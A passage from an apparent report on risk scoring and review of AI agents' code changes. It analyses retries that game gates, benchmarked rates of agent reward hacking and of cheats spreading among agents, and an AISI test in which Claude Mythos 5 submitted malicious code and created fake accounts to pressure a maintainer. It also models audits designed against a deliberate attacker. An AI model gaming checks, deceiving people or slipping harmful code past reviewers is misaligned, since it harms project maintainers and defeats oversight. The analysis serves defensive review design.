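Wang and colleagues could find the wrong patches by comparing them with a correct one, which a team reviewing new code doesn't have. The nearest substitute is probably to look for disagreement among an agent's repeated attempts.

### What retries do to a gate

An agent whose change fails a gate, such as a test suite, an AI reviewer or a limit on the risk score, can try again with almost no effort. This makes the gate much weaker than teams would expect from the usual measure, which is how often it stops a faulty change.

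Suppose a company gives its agents 100 tasks. On 80 of them, each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct. The other 20 are too hard, so every attempt is wrong. The gate passes all correct code and 10% of wrong code.

| | Changes that pass | Wrong changes among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 74.8 | 2.8 | 4% |
| Up to 20 attempts per task | 97.6 | 18.5 | 19% |

The gate is equally accurate in both rows. Retries do little harm on the easy tasks, because the next attempt is usually right. On the hard tasks, the gate stops 18 of the 20 changes if each agent gets one attempt, but it lets nearly 18 through if each agent gets 20 attempts.

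The number of attempts is therefore a useful warning sign. In this example, about 4% of the changes that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 22% of those that pass on the second, 74% on the third and over 99% on the fifth. The classic features don't include this number, but a team that runs its own agents could easily log it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, agents' pull requests with more commits were more likely to need a fix later, which is some indirect support for using the number of attempts.

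An agent can also lower a change's risk score by retrying. Suppose a change has a true risk of 10%, and the model's score for each version is off by a random amount, typically about five percentage points. If the agent writes ten versions with the same fault and submits the one with the lowest score, that score will average about 2%. A team that lets changes below 3% skip review would then usually let the fault through. The errors would average out if the agent chose versions at random, but the lowest score belongs to the version whose risk the model underestimates most.

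This selection can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a company tells its agents to "revise until the change qualifies for automatic approval". The simplest remedy is to hide the score from the agent or to use the score of the first version.

### How often agents cheat to pass

Training can have the same effect as retries, on a larger scale. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes the tests, they also reward any trick that makes the tests pass. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent might write code that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs.

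The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range of scores.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
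| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates measure cheating rather than defects in code. The scenarios aren't limited to writing code, and cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are also wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

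Cheating is also easy to miss. Efroni notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it, and so builds tasks with loopholes that a program can monitor. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to count cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treats the results as lower bounds.

Even so, the range matters for a risk model, because a team that switches its agent's underlying model could immediately make cheating many times more or less common, while the size of its code changes and the history of its files stay the same. A model's skill at reviewing code is also no guide to how often it cheats. Claude Opus 5 found the most bugs in Yang and colleagues' test of AI reviewers, but it cheated in about one run in seven.

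Agents also copy cheats from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

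Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Defect predictors normally score each change separately. But if cheating spreads, a cheat in one change is evidence about all the changes by agents that could see it. With Vaid's network rates, a reviewer who finds a cheat and then reads ten changes by neighbouring agents would expect to find about four more, while ten changes by other agents would probably contain none. Clustering also makes random audits less precise, because a team learns less about its overall cheating rate from 15 cheats copied from one source than from 15 separate ones.

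### Scores that move when the meaning doesn't

An agent can rewrite faulty code to lower its score, without fixing the fault, only if the score depends on something other than the fault. Researchers test for this by editing code without changing what it does, then checking whether the prediction stays the same. Nam and colleagues did the reverse. They altered the meaning of edits and found that the scores hardly changed.

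Risse and Böhme ran such a test on six vulnerability predictors, using two datasets, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024). They edited the functions used for training, testing or both, without changing what the code did. The predictors did worse on edited functions, and adding edited functions to the training data helped only against the kinds of edit it contained. The predictors could reach about 70% accuracy in the usual tests, but they could not distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired versions of the same functions. They had apparently learned to recognise the sort of code in which vulnerabilities occur, which helps with ranking code by its risk of accidental faults but not with checking whether a particular fault is still there.

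General language models had a similar weakness. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on 228 pieces of code. Even for the strongest, including GPT-4, one kind of superficial edit led to wrong answers in 26% of cases and another in 17%. Those models are several generations old, and the AI reviewers that do well on today's tests are probably less affected by such edits. A team could check this by repeating the experiment on its own model, using code with faults the team already knows about.

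Models that use only the classic features don't have this problem with the wording of the code, because it isn't one of their inputs. But their scores depend heavily on length, which can easily differ between two versions of the same fix.

The harm from an unstable score depends on why the code varies. If programmers happen to write the same thing in different ways, some reviewers will look at the wrong change, but these errors average out over time. If an agent is selecting for low scores, the instability always makes its faulty code less likely to be reviewed.

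### A model that submitted malicious code

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test run by AISI. Its task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's October account (AISI, 2026), the model also created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

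AISI's August *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The rate of nine runs in 43 doesn't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary work, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

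The model was pursuing its task, so its behaviour somewhat resembles cheating to pass a test. This makes little difference to the project's maintainers, because the code they received was meant to do harm and its author was actively trying to get it approved.

AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An agent's explanation of a change is therefore weak evidence that the change is safe.

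*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, tested OpenAI models in scenarios where other language models simulated the outside world. With its cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on outside projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In some attempts, it made harmless contributions before the malicious one. It may have detected the simulation, which the researchers think could explain some of this behaviour.

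An author with a clean track record will probably keep making few mistakes, but the record is poor evidence about intentions, because an author who plans to do harm can submit harmless changes first. This is a problem for any system that relies on track records. In a model that uses the classic experience features, each harmless change would lower the author's risk score. A rule that relaxes review after 60 clean days would also reduce scrutiny of the author's later changes.

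Defect predictors also have almost no deliberately harmful code to learn from, because their training data contain thousands of accidental defects and few, if any, known attacks. In the UK incident, a person who looked at the code stopped it, which is encouraging, but one refused pull request isn't enough to estimate how many such changes reviewers would catch. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

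### When the author knows where people look

Reading changes in order of p × d × h / c assumes that p, the chance that a change is faulty, doesn't depend on the review plan. That is reasonable for accidental faults. But an author who wants to do harm and knows the plan can put harmful code in the changes that the team has decided to skip, which raises p for those changes.

Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, originally to plan arms control inspections. In an inspection game, one side can make only a limited number of inspections, and the other decides where to break the rules. The inspector's best plan usually involves some random choice, because the other side can get around any fixed plan it knows.

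Suppose a team sorts its changes into classes. With h and d as before, let a be the audit probability, which is the chance that somebody reads any given change in the class. An attacker who puts one malicious change into the class can expect to do

h(1 − d·a)

of harm, and will choose the class where this is highest. The team should choose the audit probabilities that make the highest value as low as possible.

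Imagine 100 changes to payment code, where an attack would do 3 units of harm, and 900 other changes, where it would do 2. The team has time for 100 reviews, and d is 0.5. If the team spends x reviews on the payment code, the two classes are equally attractive when

3(1 − 0.5 × x/100) = 2(1 − 0.5 × (100 − x)/900),

which gives x ≈ 69. The table compares this plan with some others.

| Payment reviews | Other reviews | Harm from attacking payments | Harm from attacking the rest | What the attacker can expect |
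|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 69 | 31 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The second row is what the team would get by picking 100 of the 1,000 changes at random. This is only slightly better than no review, because the attacker targets the payment code, where 90% of the changes are unread. The third row is what the value-per-minute rule would recommend if all changes were equally likely to be faulty and took equally long to read. The attacker then avoids the payment code and faces no risk of being caught.

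The plan in the last row is best because any shift away from it makes one class more attractive to the attacker. It also limits the expected harm to 1.97 whatever the attacker does, so the team doesn't need to guess how clever or well informed the attacker is.

The improvement over reading only payment code is small, though (less than 2%). Most of the benefit comes from the first 67 payment reviews, which reduce the risk in payment code to the level of the rest of the code. The other 33 reviews are spread over so many changes that they barely affect the chance of catching any one attack, but they ensure that no part of the code is certain to go unread.

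The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some matter far more than others:

- **The attacker can't predict which changes people will read.** If the team always reads the 69 longest payment changes, an attacker can write a short one and expect the full 3 units of harm.
- **The team knows how much harm each class can do.** If an attack through the other 900 changes could also do 3 units of harm, the attacker can expect 2.95, and the plan has achieved almost nothing. This could happen if a harmless-looking reporting tool has access to the payment database.
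- **Reviewers catch half of the attacks they read.** An author who hides a fault on purpose can presumably make it harder to spot than an accident. If d is below one third, the payment code stays the more attractive target even when people read all of it, so the team should spend all 100 reviews there. At d = 0.1, the attacker can still expect 2.7.
- **Getting caught costs the attacker nothing beyond the failed attempt.** A penalty would make even rare audits more of a deterrent, but it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent, or whether the agent would take it into account.

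The plan also doesn't account for accidental bugs. Reviewers still need to look for them, and the 31 changes picked at random will usually not be the ones most likely to contain them.

### Repeated attempts

Rare audits are more useful against an attacker who has to succeed many times. Suppose a team reads 20 of every 900 low-risk changes, picked at random, and d is again 0.5. One malicious change has a chance of 20/900 × 0.5, or about 1.1%, of being caught. If the attacker makes 50 attempts, each in a fresh batch of 900 changes, the chance that reviewers catch at least one is

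1 − (1 − 0.5 × 20/900)^50 ≈ 0.43.

With 20 audits per batch, the team would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of 200 attempts. If it doubled its audits to 40 per batch, it would have a 67% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts.

This calculation multiplies the chances of escaping, so it is valid only if the attempts are independent. The random draws are independent if the team makes a new one for every batch, but the reviewers' misses may not be. Suppose that d is 0.5 because reviewers always recognise half of the tricks and never recognise the other half, and that the attacker uses the same trick every time. The chance of catching at least one of the 50 attempts then falls to 34%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many attempts there are. Using reviewers with different backgrounds, or a different AI model to assist them, would help only if they recognise tricks that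 the others miss.

Catching one malicious change is useful only if the team realises it was deliberate. A reviewer may mistake it for an accident, correct the line and move on, and the next attempt then has the same chance of succeeding as the last. To prevent this, the team would have to investigate how each serious fault came about and recheck the same agent's earlier changes, including the ones that nobody read.

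Even if the team stops the attacker for good at the first catch, about 38 of the 50 malicious changes will already have been merged on average. This might be tolerable if each change does only a little harm, as when an attacker gradually weakens a program's error checks. But random audits at this rate would miss a single malicious change about 99% of the time, so they offer almost no protection against an attack that needs to work only once.
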